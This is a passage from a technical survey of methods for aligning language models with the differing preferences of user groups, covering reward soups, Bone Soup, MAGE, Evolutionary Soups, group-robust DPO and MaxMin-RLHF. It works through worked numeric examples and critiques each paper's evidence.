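The simulated users in these experiments had only the three preferences assigned to them, and the crowdworkers judged responses against those preferences, not their own. The win rates therefore measure how well a soup follows a declared combination of preferences, not whether such combinations describe what people want. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences change and may not fit a predefined list.

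A developer who uses soups to serve a preference group has to assume that the group's wishes are close to a mixture of the experts' objectives. Let $r_g$ be the group's reward and $R_1, \dots, R_N$ the experts' rewards. Under the same linear approximation, a soup is exactly right for the group only if

$$r_g(x,y) = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(x,y) + c(x)$$

with the same mixing weights for every prompt. The term $c(x)$ can be anything, since it cancels in every comparison. On every pair of responses, the group's margin must then be the same weighted average of the experts' margins.

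A group may want answers to cite their sources, which none of the six experts learned to do. All six experts then have a margin of about zero between two responses that differ only in whether they cite a source, so every soup does too. If 90% of the group prefers the response with the source, a soup's log loss is 0.69 whatever the mixing weights, compared with 0.33 for a reward fitted to the group.

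The developer could use the informative expert as a proxy, because thorough answers tend to include more citations. If this expert has a margin of 1 in favour of the cited response, using it lowers the loss to 0.41. But it also favours long answers without citations. On pairs where the group doesn't care about length, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.81.

A different problem arises when the experts cover what the group wants but its preferences vary by topic. Suppose a group prefers short answers to everyday questions and long answers to medical questions, each by a margin of 2. The concise expert has a margin of 2 in favour of short answers on both topics, and the informative expert has a margin of −2. A soup that gives the concise expert a share of $\lambda$ has a margin of $4\lambda - 2$ on every question. If 80% of questions are everyday ones, the best share is about 0.75.

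| Margin in favour of short answers | Loss on everyday questions | Loss on medical questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best soup: 0.99 on both topics | 0.43 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| Group's own: 2 and −2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On medical questions, the group would do better with a policy that favored neither short nor long answers. A single soup averages over topics just as a pooled reward averages over groups, so most of the error falls on the less common topic. A policy instructed in words could in principle follow "short, except on medical questions". Prompted-MORL did not test this, since it was trained only on fixed combinations that applied to every prompt.

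Before merging, developers can test the assumption that a group's preferences are a mixture of the experts' objectives. They need pairwise comparisons from members of the group and, for each pair, the difference between the two responses' rewards under each expert's objective. Logistic regression then finds the non-negative weights on those differences that best predict the group's choices. If the weighted differences predict choices on new pairs much less accurately than a reward model fitted directly to the group, the assumption is false and searching over mixing weights will not help. Splitting the errors by topic would reveal a case like the medical one.

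### Bone Soup: experts trained on combined rewards

Later methods mostly take the list of rewards as given and try to find better compromises between them. Bone Soup changes what the experts train on. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) describes Bone Soup as part of a larger framework called MAGE.

In Bone Soup, each expert trains on a weighted sum of all the rewards, in which one reward dominates. With two rewards, the experts' objectives are

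$$h_1 = b R_1 + (1-b) R_2, \qquad h_2 = (1-b) R_1 + b R_2$$

where $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $n$ rewards, the dominant one has weight $b$ and the others share the rest equally.

Because the experts now train on mixtures, the user's preference weights no longer serve directly as mixing weights. Suppose the user gives $R_1$ a weight of $\mu$, and let $\lambda$ be the first expert's share. Counted through both experts, $R_1$ then has a total weight of $b\lambda + (1-b)(1-\lambda)$. Setting this equal to $\mu$ gives

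$$\lambda = \frac{\mu + b - 1}{2b - 1}$$

For more rewards, Bone Soup puts the experts' reward weights in the columns of a matrix $B$ and solves $\mu = B\lambda$ to get $\lambda = B^{-1}\mu$. When $B$ is the identity matrix, this reduces to an ordinary soup with $\lambda = \mu$.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the even soup scored −1.25 on both rewards, while the best compromise scored −0.80. With $b = 0.8$, the average of the two new experts scores −0.83, and with $b = 0.6$ it is within 0.001 of the best compromise. The new experts lie closer to the compromises that users want, so the straight line between them is shorter and can deviate less from those compromises.

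Moving the experts inwards makes extreme preferences harder to serve. At $b = 0.6$, a user who cares only about $R_1$ needs mixing weights of 3 and −2. The resulting soup lies far outside the segment between the two experts, so linear mode connectivity does not ensure that it will perform well. At $b = 0.8$, the weights are less extreme, at 1.33 and −0.33. Xie and colleagues say that experts that are too similar also give the user less control. They choose $b$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running a fifth of the training and comparing the resulting fronts. They report that extrapolated models nevertheless outperformed experts trained on a single reward.

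A possible reason is that combined rewards make training steadier. In a question-answering task, training on factuality alone moved the policy away from its reference model so quickly that the run had to stop early. An expert trained mostly on factuality, with some weight on the other rewards, could train for longer and ended up more factual. The other rewards may partly correct the errors of any one reward model.

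Xie and colleagues also prove that Bone Soup beats ordinary soups for a wide range of preferences when each reward is quadratic and curves equally in all directions. At $b = 0.6$, this range covers $\mu$ from about 0.14 to 0.86. However, the proof compares Bone Soup only with soups that set $\lambda = \mu$. With such rewards, every best compromise lies on the line between the two single-reward experts, so an ordinary soup with well-chosen mixing weights would be optimal. The two-weight example makes a stronger case for Bone Soup because its best compromise lies off that line.

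### MAGE: guiding the merged model as it writes

MAGE uses the Bone Soup model as a starting point and then steers it while it generates text. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each reward, the developer trains a value model, which estimates how highly the finished response will score if a given token comes next. MAGE can average the weights of these value models too, using the user's preference weights, so that only one has to run. It then picks the token $y$ that maximises

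$$\pi_{\text{soup}}(y \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(\gamma V(x, y_{<t}, y)\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $V$ is the estimated score and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. In place of a trained value model, the developer can use the logarithm of the ratio between a reward-trained expert's probability for the token and the reference model's.

Guidance reweights a model's next tokens, so it does little good if the model gives almost no probability to the kind of answer a user wants. When Xie and colleagues applied guidance to one fixed model for all users, the results covered only a narrow part of the trade-off at every guidance strength they tried. Building a new soup for each preference produced a much wider front.

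The main experiments used Llama 2 7B with ten sets of preference weights. The existing methods tested included rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and MOD, which runs all the experts and combines their predictions for each token. The metric was hypervolume, where higher is better.

- For helpfulness against harmlessness, MAGE scored 15.3% above the best existing method, MOD, and 4.4% above Bone Soup alone.
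- For helpfulness against humour, it scored 28.3% above rewarded soups, the best existing method here, and 15.8% above Bone Soup. This implies that Bone Soup alone was about 11% better than rewarded soups.
- For the quality of Reddit summaries against their faithfulness, Bone Soup alone fell short of Rewards-in-Context. Guidance raised its hypervolume by 4.2%, enough to take the lead.

Running a separate value model for each reward gave the top scores on the first two tasks. On helpfulness against harmlessness, merging the value models lowered the score by only 1.9%. All these figures depend on small reward models that also defined the training objectives. The helpfulness and harmlessness models agree with human choices on only 73% and 74% of test pairs, and the humour model is a classifier trained to tell jokes from other text. A method that achieves higher scores may partly be exploiting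 the reward models' errors.

### Evolutionary Soups: mixing weights that depend on the context

Bone Soup still uses one set of mixing weights for every prompt. Evolutionary Soups, from August 2026, lets the mixing weights vary by prompt. Kong and colleagues argue that even with the same preference weights, a harmless question can use more of the helpfulness expert, while a dangerous one needs more of the harmlessness expert.

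Their evidence comes from searching for the best mixing weights on each prompt separately. Setting $\lambda = \mu$ loses up to 24.7% compared with this search, so that figure is an upper limit on what any prompt-dependent method could recover. The limit is probably higher than such a method could reach, because the search picks the best-scoring of many responses after the fact. On summaries, the search gained between 4% and 19% even for users who cared about a single reward and had nothing to balance.

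The method keeps all the experts loaded as adapters on one frozen base model. A small network, called a gate, computes new mixing weights in every layer of the model from the numbers that represent the text at that point. If $h$ stands for these numbers in layer $\ell$, the output of the layer's feed-forward block is

$$o^{(\ell)} = F^{(\ell)}(h) + \sum_i \lambda_i^{(\ell)}(h)\, \Delta_i^{(\ell)}(h)$$

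where $F^{(\ell)}$ is the frozen block, $\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ is expert $i$'s adapter and $\lambda_i^{(\ell)}(h)$ is its mixing weight. The weights still sum to one in each layer, and some can be exactly zero. Since the formula adds up the outputs of complete adapters, it avoids the error that comes from averaging their factors separately.

The gate receives no information about the user. Developers instead evolve a population of 20 or 40 gates that strike different balances:

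1. They create new gates by combining the parameters of existing ones and adding random changes.
2. They score old and new gates on a fresh batch of prompts, with a separate average for each reward.
3. They discard every gate that another gate beats on all rewards. From the rest, they repeatedly keep whichever adds most to the hypervolume of those already kept.

After several dozen rounds, the developer picks the gate with the best scores for a given user's preference weights. Each round uses new prompts for scoring, so a poor gate is unlikely to survive long by luck.

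Kong and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with three sets of rewards: helpfulness and safety; harmlessness, helpfulness and humour; and three qualities of summaries. The table shows results averaged over 11 or 21 sets of preference weights, with each reward rescaled from 0 to 1. The shortfall is the largest weighted distance from the ideal score on any reward, so lower is better.

| Rewards | Measure | Rewarded soups | Evolutionary Soups | Retraining for each weighting |
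|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, safe | Weighted sum | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.709 |
| Helpful, safe | Shortfall | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.236 |
| Harmless, helpful, humorous | Weighted sum | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.746 |
| Harmless, helpful, humorous | Shortfall | 0.169 | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| Summary qualities | Weighted sum | 0.665 | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| Summary qualities | Shortfall | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.268 |

Evolutionary Soups had weighted sums 3% to 10% higher than rewarded soups and shortfalls 12% to 29% smaller. It also had higher average weighted sums and smaller shortfalls on every task than the other methods tested, including MOD, Rewards-in-Context and HoE. The gains over rewarded soups were concentrated among users who wanted a balance between objectives. On helpfulness and safety, with equal preference weights, Evolutionary Soups had a weighted sum of 0.613 and rewarded soups 0.517, but for users who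 cared about only one of the two, rewarded soups did as well or very slightly better. Retraining did worse than Evolutionary Soups on both measures in two of the three tasks, probably because its training runs fell short of their optima, as in the Panacea experiments.

The comparison also favours Evolutionary Soups because it could choose the best of up to 40 candidates, while rewarded soups simply set $\lambda = \mu$. A simpler version, which evolved prompt-dependent mixing weights but used the same weights for all layers, helps to separate the effect of this choice from that of varying the weights by layer. On helpfulness and safety, it reached a weighted sum of only 0.750, the same as rewarded soups, which suggests that the gain comes from varying the weights by layer. But on Qwen2 7B, the simpler version scored 0.804 and the full method 0.806, so the benefit of separate weights for each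 layer may depend heavily on the base model.

Context-dependent weights might serve the group that wants short everyday answers and long medical ones, but the selection procedure would not find the right gate by itself because it uses only each reward's average over all prompts. If everyday and medical prompts were equally common, a gate that did the opposite, giving long everyday answers and short medical ones, could have the same average scores for concision and informativeness. To tell the two gates apart, the developer would have to score them with a reward fitted to the group's own judgements.

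None of these methods helps the group that wants sources. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen experts limit what any gate can achieve, and Bone Soup only recombines rewards that the developer already has. To serve that group, the developer must first learn that it wants sources and then train a new expert, as Jang and colleagues did when they added sassy and sarcastic styles.

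## Group-robust direct preference optimization

Group-robust training fits one policy directly to the comparisons from every group and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. Unlike merging, it does not require a list of objectives or an expert for each.

### Minimising the largest group loss

The method extends group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a technique from image and text classification. Standard training minimises the average loss on the training data, which works well if future users resemble that data. Group DRO prepares for any mixture of the known groups, including a population that consists of one group alone. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of group $g$ for a model with weights $\theta$, and let $q_g$ be the group's share of the future population. The objective is

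$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the groups' losses cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst possible mixture therefore puts all its weight on the worst-served group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one of them, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the group where it was least accurate.

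Switching to group DRO was often not enough to improve accuracy on the worst group, because a large network can fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves nothing to rebalance. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's test accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. Much stronger regularisation stopped the network from fitting every example, and worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with standard training. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, stopping early gave worst-group accuracy of 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with standard training, though average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO (81.4% compared with 82.8%).

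A simpler approach gives small groups more weight from the start. This came close to group DRO on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below standard training. Group size is a poor basis for choosing weights when some groups are harder to fit than others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed set of example weights gives the same result as the robust objective, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem.

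### A game between the policy and the group weights

Ramesh and colleagues apply the same idea to preference data. They look for the reward that minimises the largest of the groups' log losses, then replace the reward with DPO's expression for it in terms of the policy. The result is the objective of group-robust direct preference optimization (GR-DPO):

$$\min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

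$\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$, $K$ is the number of groups, and the group weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The paper calls the general method GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

The objective is a zero-sum game in which one player adjusts the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. If training changes only the model's final layer and the reference policy is uniform, the loss is convex in the policy's parameters and linear in the weights. The game then has an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The equilibrium policy is the best one for the equilibrium weights, so ordinary DPO with those weights held fixed would produce it. Ramesh and colleagues summarise the method as carefully weighted DPO.

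The groups can also be topics or tasks, such as mathematics and physics. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on preference data for questions about EU financial regulation, sets out the same objective.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm alternates small moves by the two players. Let $N_g$ be the number of comparisons from group $g$ and $N$ the total. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, then draw one of its comparisons.
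2. Compute the DPO loss $\ell$ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the policy's parameters by $-\eta_\theta \frac{N}{N_g}\alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate. If this takes them outside the permitted range, move them back to the nearest permitted point.

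Suppose 700 comparisons come from group A and 300 from group B, each group has a weight of 0.5, and $\eta_\alpha = 0.1$. The policy currently has a margin of 0.80 in favour of response a. The algorithm draws a comparison in which a member of group B chose response b, which gives a loss of 1.17. Since $N/N_B$ is 3.33, the algorithm multiplies B's weight by $\exp(0.39)$, or 1.48, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 brings B's weight to 0.60. The policy's parameter update is then $3.33 \times 0.60$, or about 2, times the size of an ordinary DPO step.

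The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. Smaller groups are sampled less often, but each of their comparisons has a proportionally larger effect, so the differences in group size cancel out on average. Before rescaling, the logarithm of each group's weight grows on average by $\eta_\alpha L_g$ per iteration. The weights therefore reflect accumulated losses and keep moving apart as long as the groups' losses differ.

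The correction does not stop the policy from overfitting to a small group, whose training loss can be much lower than its loss on new data. To address this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

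Within a group, the gradient step works as in DPO:

$$-\alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell = \alpha_g\, \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_g,y_l) - r_\theta(x_g,y_w)\big)\,\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_g) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_g)\big]$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward that the policy implies and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group label added. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and $\alpha_g$ is larger for groups with high accumulated loss.

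Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the loss is non-negative and convex in the parameters, and if the loss, its gradient and the parameters all stay within limits $B_\ell$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\Theta$. After $T$ iterations, the average of the parameters over all iterations has an expected worst-group loss that exceeds the minimum by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10\,N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \ln K}{T}}$$

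Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations. A very small group also slows convergence. With two groups, $N/\min_g N_g$ is 2 if they are equal in size and 100 if one supplies 1% of the data, so the second case needs 50 times as many iterations for the same bound. Drawing the groups with equal probability would replace this factor with $K$, but the researchers found sampling by size more numerically stable. The convexity assumption holds when training changes only the final layer, but not for the low-rank adapters in their language-model experiment, which changed every layer.

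### What the group label changes

Unlike the classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained, which never received the group as an input, GR-DPO trains a conditional policy by adding the group label to the prompt. Conditioning on the group removes much of the need for robustness, because a conditional policy with enough capacity and data can reach each group's own optimum without a robust objective.

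Ramesh and colleagues prove a version of this in their Proposition 2 (3.2 in the published paper). Suppose a developer already has a reward for each group and wants the policy that maximises the worst group's reward after the KL penalty. The usual closed-form solution maximises the penalised reward for every group at once, so the robust problem has the same solution as the ordinary one. They conclude that robustness brings no benefit at this step, and apply it to the loss on the comparisons instead.

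But the same argument applies to that loss. In the two-group example, ordinary DPO with the group label in the prompt gives group A a loss of 0.33 and group B a loss of 0.50. GR-DPO cannot improve on 0.50, since that is the lowest loss any policy can achieve for group B. It can only make a difference when the groups compete, for example because no single set of parameters suits them all or because training is too short for every group to reach its optimum. Scarce data has a similar effect, because the policy may not learn how the groups differ.

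### Tests with the label in the prompt

The main synthetic experiment creates this kind of competition. A policy chooses among eight actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of four features. The weights are (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other. Working through the formulas shows that both groups give every action the same reward, because the features also swap places between the groups. The groups conflict only because the policy has one set of four weights and they need different ones.

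Ramesh and colleagues compared GR-DPO with ordinary DPO and with DPO weighted by the inverse of group size, using 300 generated comparisons per run and averaging the results over 20 runs. When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80% of the data, GR-DPO was only slightly better than weighted DPO. It had a clearer advantage when one group's comparisons were also harder because the responses had more similar rewards.

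They ran the same tests with a second loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO. When each pair has only one label, the data make it look as if people always prefer the chosen response, so DPO can raise the margin without limit. IPO instead gives the margin a finite target. If $h$ is the log-ratio difference inside the DPO loss, before multiplication by $\beta$, IPO minimises the average of $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. Its group-robust version, GR-IPO, applies the same group weights to this squared loss. When training changes only the final layer, each policy update is a weighted linear regression with an exact solution.

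For the test on real opinions, the researchers used GR-IPO to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small open model, on GlobalOpinionQA questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 (China) and 712 (Japan) items. The prompt named the country and listed the answer options, and the model replied with a letter. The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. The researchers compared GR-IPO with ordinary IPO trained on the same prompts.

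Averaged over five random seeds, GR-IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between countries. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. The published version's axis labels run from 1,600 to 2,000 for the worst country's loss and from 70% to 75% for its accuracy, so the gain in accuracy is probably a few percentage points. The losses look large because, with $\beta = 0.01$, even a policy identical to the reference has an IPO loss of $1/(4\beta^2)$, or 2,500.

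GR-IPO raised the weights of the two countries that had the lowest accuracy before this stage of training. If the plots number the countries in the order the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by the inverse of group size, which the experiment did not include, would have reduced its weight despite its low accuracy.

The evidence is fairly weak. With 10% of the data held out, each country had only about 31 to 71 test items, so a single answer could change its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The tuned learning rate was also twice as high for GR-IPO as for IPO. The researchers lowered GR-IPO's rate when the worst country's loss stopped improving, but used the average loss to decide when to lower IPO's. Some of the gain may come from these learning-rate differences rather than from the group weights.

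### Two groups that disagree, without a label

Robust training has a much larger effect on a group-blind policy, which has to use one margin for everyone. On a single pair, if a share $p_g$ of group $g$ prefers a to b, the group's log loss at margin $m$ is

$$L_g(m) = \log(1+e^m) - p_g\, m$$

The first term is the same for both groups, so their losses differ by

$$L_B(m) - L_A(m) = (p_A - p_B)\,m$$

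In the two-group example, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.2$. Group B has the larger loss at any positive margin and group A at any negative margin, and in both cases moving the margin toward zero reduces the larger loss. The worst-group loss is therefore lowest at a margin of zero. The same is true of any two groups if a majority of one prefers a and a majority of the other prefers b.

Reducing the margin from the pooled value of 0.80 to zero lowers group B's loss from 1.01 to 0.69 and raises group A's from 0.45 to 0.69. The result does not depend on the groups' sizes, so it would be the same if group B were 1% of the population. In the game, the weights settle at 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, so the weighted preference for a is exactly 0.5.

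When the margin is zero, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between a and b. If the reference policy gives a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, so does the trained policy, at any value of $\beta$. The compromise is therefore neutral only relative to the reference policy, and any lean that policy already has towards one group remains after training.

The policy can still learn what the groups agree on. Suppose the data also include pairs on which 90% of each group prefers the same response. These pairs add equally to both groups' losses, so they do not affect the balance between them. The policy learns a margin of 2.20 on the agreed pairs and keeps a margin of zero on the disputed pair.

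IPO gives the same result. The two groups' losses differ by $2(p_A - p_B)h/\beta$, which also changes sign at zero.

In a synthetic test by Ramesh and colleagues, the features are identical for both groups and only the reward weights differ, so the test is in effect group-blind. When one group's preferences were harder to learn, GR-DPO still chose better actions for the worst-served group than the other methods did. GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO but chose worse actions, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Another possible reason is that a compromise between opposed groups leaves small margins, so minor errors can change which action ranks first.

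### When one group is less decided

Now suppose that both groups prefer a, group A with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.6. Group B has the larger loss at any positive margin, so the worst-group optimum is group B's own optimal margin, $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, and group A has no influence on it.

With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the policy now gives response $a$ only 60% of the time, even though nine in ten members of group A want it. Pooling the groups, with 70% of the data from A and 30% from B, would raise this to 81%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the difference nearly disappears, because both policies almost always give $a$.

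This happens because part of each group's loss comes from disagreement within the group, which no policy can remove. Even at its own best margin, group A has a loss of 0.33 and group B a loss of 0.67. Comparing the two losses directly makes group B look badly served even when it could not be served any better. The disagreement in group B may reflect varied tastes, but it may also reflect careless labelling. If everyone in group B preferred a nine times in ten but picked at random on three-quarters of the pairs, the group's recorded preference would be 0.6. Robust training would then weaken a preference that both groups share.

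A remedy is to subtract each group's irreducible loss and minimise the largest excess:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \big[L_g(\pi) - L_g^*\big]$$

where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that any policy could achieve for group $g$. On this pair, the two excesses are equal at a margin of 1.16.

| Criterion | Margin | Group A's loss | A's excess | Group B's loss | B's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 70% A and 30% B | 1.45 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
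| Smallest worst-group loss | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Smallest worst excess loss | 1.16 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The remedy changes the earlier example less. For preferences of 0.9 and 0.2, the best margin moves from zero to 0.25, slightly in favour of a, because group A's preference is stronger, so opposed groups still get a compromise close to the reference policy.

A developer has to estimate $L_g^*$, for example by training a separate policy for each group and measuring its loss on new comparisons. This estimate is likely to be too high for a small group, because its policy has little data to learn from. The group's excess loss would then look smaller than it is, and the group would get too little weight.

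Adding the group label does not fully solve the problem. If the irreducible loss is 0.33 for group A and 0.50 for group B, the weight gradually moves to group B even after its policy is as good as possible. Group A's margin could then be anywhere from about 0.6 to 4.9 without affecting the worst-group loss, although its best margin is 2.20. The GlobalOpinionQA test could not reveal this because each country's most common answer was always the preferred one, so the training data contained no disagreement within a country.

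### Between the average and the worst case

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when groups have similar amounts of data and similar difficulty, and that it can reduce average performance or that of the best-served group. It also requires known groups, though they suggest that clustering could find groups when no labels exist. For developers who care less about the worst case, they propose a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

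$$(1-\chi)\sum_g w_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

where $w_g$ is a fixed weight for each group. Setting $\chi = 0$ gives a weighted average, and $\chi = 1$ gives GR-DPO. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

Raising $\chi$ above a certain value can have no further effect on the policy. In the original two-group example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best margin falls from 0.80 at $\chi = 0$ to 0.37 at $\chi = 0.2$ and reaches zero at about 0.39. Any higher value gives the same policy on this pair. With equal weights, the margin reaches zero at about 0.14.

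*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead limits how far the group weights can move from the training proportions. If group B's weight can rise by at most 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.4, the margin is 0.49. The margin reaches zero when the weight can rise by about 0.27. This limit may be easier to interpret than $\chi$ because it describes how much the developer expects the mix of users to change.

### A later test

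TPO combines three kinds of robustness. It adjusts the group weights, trains on slightly altered versions of the prompts, and allows for some wrong preference labels. Jian and Yang also tested each part alone. The group-only version includes the method of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case. The paper names that method as a baseline but gives it no separate row in the results.

The test used a dataset of emotional texts, and reward functions supplied the preferences. An algorithm sorted the examples into six clusters by the content of the prompts and responses, and the mix of clusters differed between training and testing. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each policy ranked correctly in its worst cluster.

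| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.15 | 83.44 |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.76 | 83.39 |

Adjusting the group weights had almost no effect, even though the test was designed around a change in the group mix. On Qwen2.5, altering the prompts alone raised worst-cluster accuracy to 80.43%, and the full method reached 81.65%. This may be because the policy's main problem was generalizing to new texts, which group weights do not address.

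This is only limited evidence against GR-DPO. The clusters were groups of texts, not people with conflicting preferences, and both models were small. A policy can also infer the cluster from the text itself, so fitting one cluster may hardly have worsened the fit to the others. A better test would have different groups of people judge the same pairs, and would compare ordinary DPO, DPO weighted by group size and GR-DPO, each with and without the group label.

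Jian and Yang also prove a bound on the error in TPO's fitted parameters, under assumptions that include a final-layer policy. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it would take 16 times as much data from that group. Robust training therefore does not remove the need to collect more of that group's judgements.

### Robustness to noisy labels

Several other methods called robust DPO protect against wrong labels rather than protecting groups. The two aims can require opposite changes. In the original example, a developer might attribute the extra dissent to careless labelling and correct for it, which raises the margin from 0.80 to 2.20. If the dissenting labels come from group B, this correction raises group B's loss to 1.86. Group-robust training on the same data lowers the margin to zero.

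Other methods do not assume a known error rate and make the policy more cautious instead. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers a range of preference probabilities around the recorded one and trains against the least favourable. If the recorded probability is $q$, the range contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \leq \rho$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $q = 0.69$ and $\rho = 0.04$, the least favourable probability for a positive margin is 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.40. This happens to help group B, but the protection depends on how visible the group is in the pooled data. If group B were only 3% of annotators, $q$ would be 0.88 and the margin about 1.5, whereas the group-robust margin would still be zero.

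The label-noise part of TPO allows for a share $\rho$ of the labels on each recorded comparison to be wrong. This adds $\rho \max(m, 0)$ to the DPO loss, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the recorded choice. For $\rho$ below one half, the loss is then lowest at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the target margin is 2.94, whereas ordinary DPO on a pair with a single label would keep raising the margin. The assumed error rate determines the target, which is the same regardless of who made the judgement unless the developer sets a different rate for each group.

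Jian and Yang tested this protection by flipping labels in the training data. When they chose the pairs at random, rDPO, which corrects for random flips, did best. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward margins, TPO did best at high flip rates. These second errors follow a pattern, so they look more like the judgements of a consistent minority, and a developer who has only the flipped labels cannot tell such errors from minority judgements. Asking the same annotators to judge some pairs again would help, because careless annotators contradict themselves more often than people who hold a firm minority preference.

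## Learning hidden groups and serving the worst-off one

Group-robust DPO needs a group label for every comparison, and many datasets lack these labels. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, infers the groups from the judgements. It fits a separate reward to each group, then trains a single policy, which isn't told which group a user belongs to, to raise the reward of whichever group currently receives the least.

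### Sorting annotators into groups

The first stage uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the information is missing. Here the missing part is each annotator's group. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with a rough reward model for each, and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that person's choices, multiplied together.
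2. Refit each group's reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator in the two-group example judges five pairs like a and b, and chooses the a-type response three times. Group A's reward gives these choices a probability of $0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0073$, and group B's gives them $0.2^3 \times 0.8^2 = 0.0051$, so the algorithm assigns the annotator to group A. Although the evidence is weak, it counts all five judgements as group A's, whereas standard EM would count each one partly towards both groups. If the reward models are accurate, the algorithm misassigns about 1% of group A and 6% of group B with five judgements per person, and 10% and 20% with one.

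But accurate reward models are unlikely with so little data. If everyone judges only one pair, a and b, the algorithm can put everyone who chose a in one group and everyone who chose b in the other. Each group then looks unanimous, so refitting keeps pushing the two groups' margins further apart. This would happen even if everyone had the same mixed tastes.

Pairwise choices can fail to reveal hidden groups, however many annotators there are. Suppose half the population ranks three responses 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1. Every pair then splits the population evenly, as if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because only two of the six possible orders would appear in the first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises a more general argument by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that pairwise choices can be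 insufficient when groups are hidden, and that developers may need judgements over three responses.

EM can also converge to a poor solution. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find groups in regression data and notes that the result may depend on the starting point. In the paper's simulations, the method started with half the observations reassigned at random and still recovered the groups' parameters better than one pooled regression. The paper suggests choosing the number of groups with a criterion such as AIC or BIC, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra parameters.

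### Raising the lowest reward

With a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, the second stage looks for the policy

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

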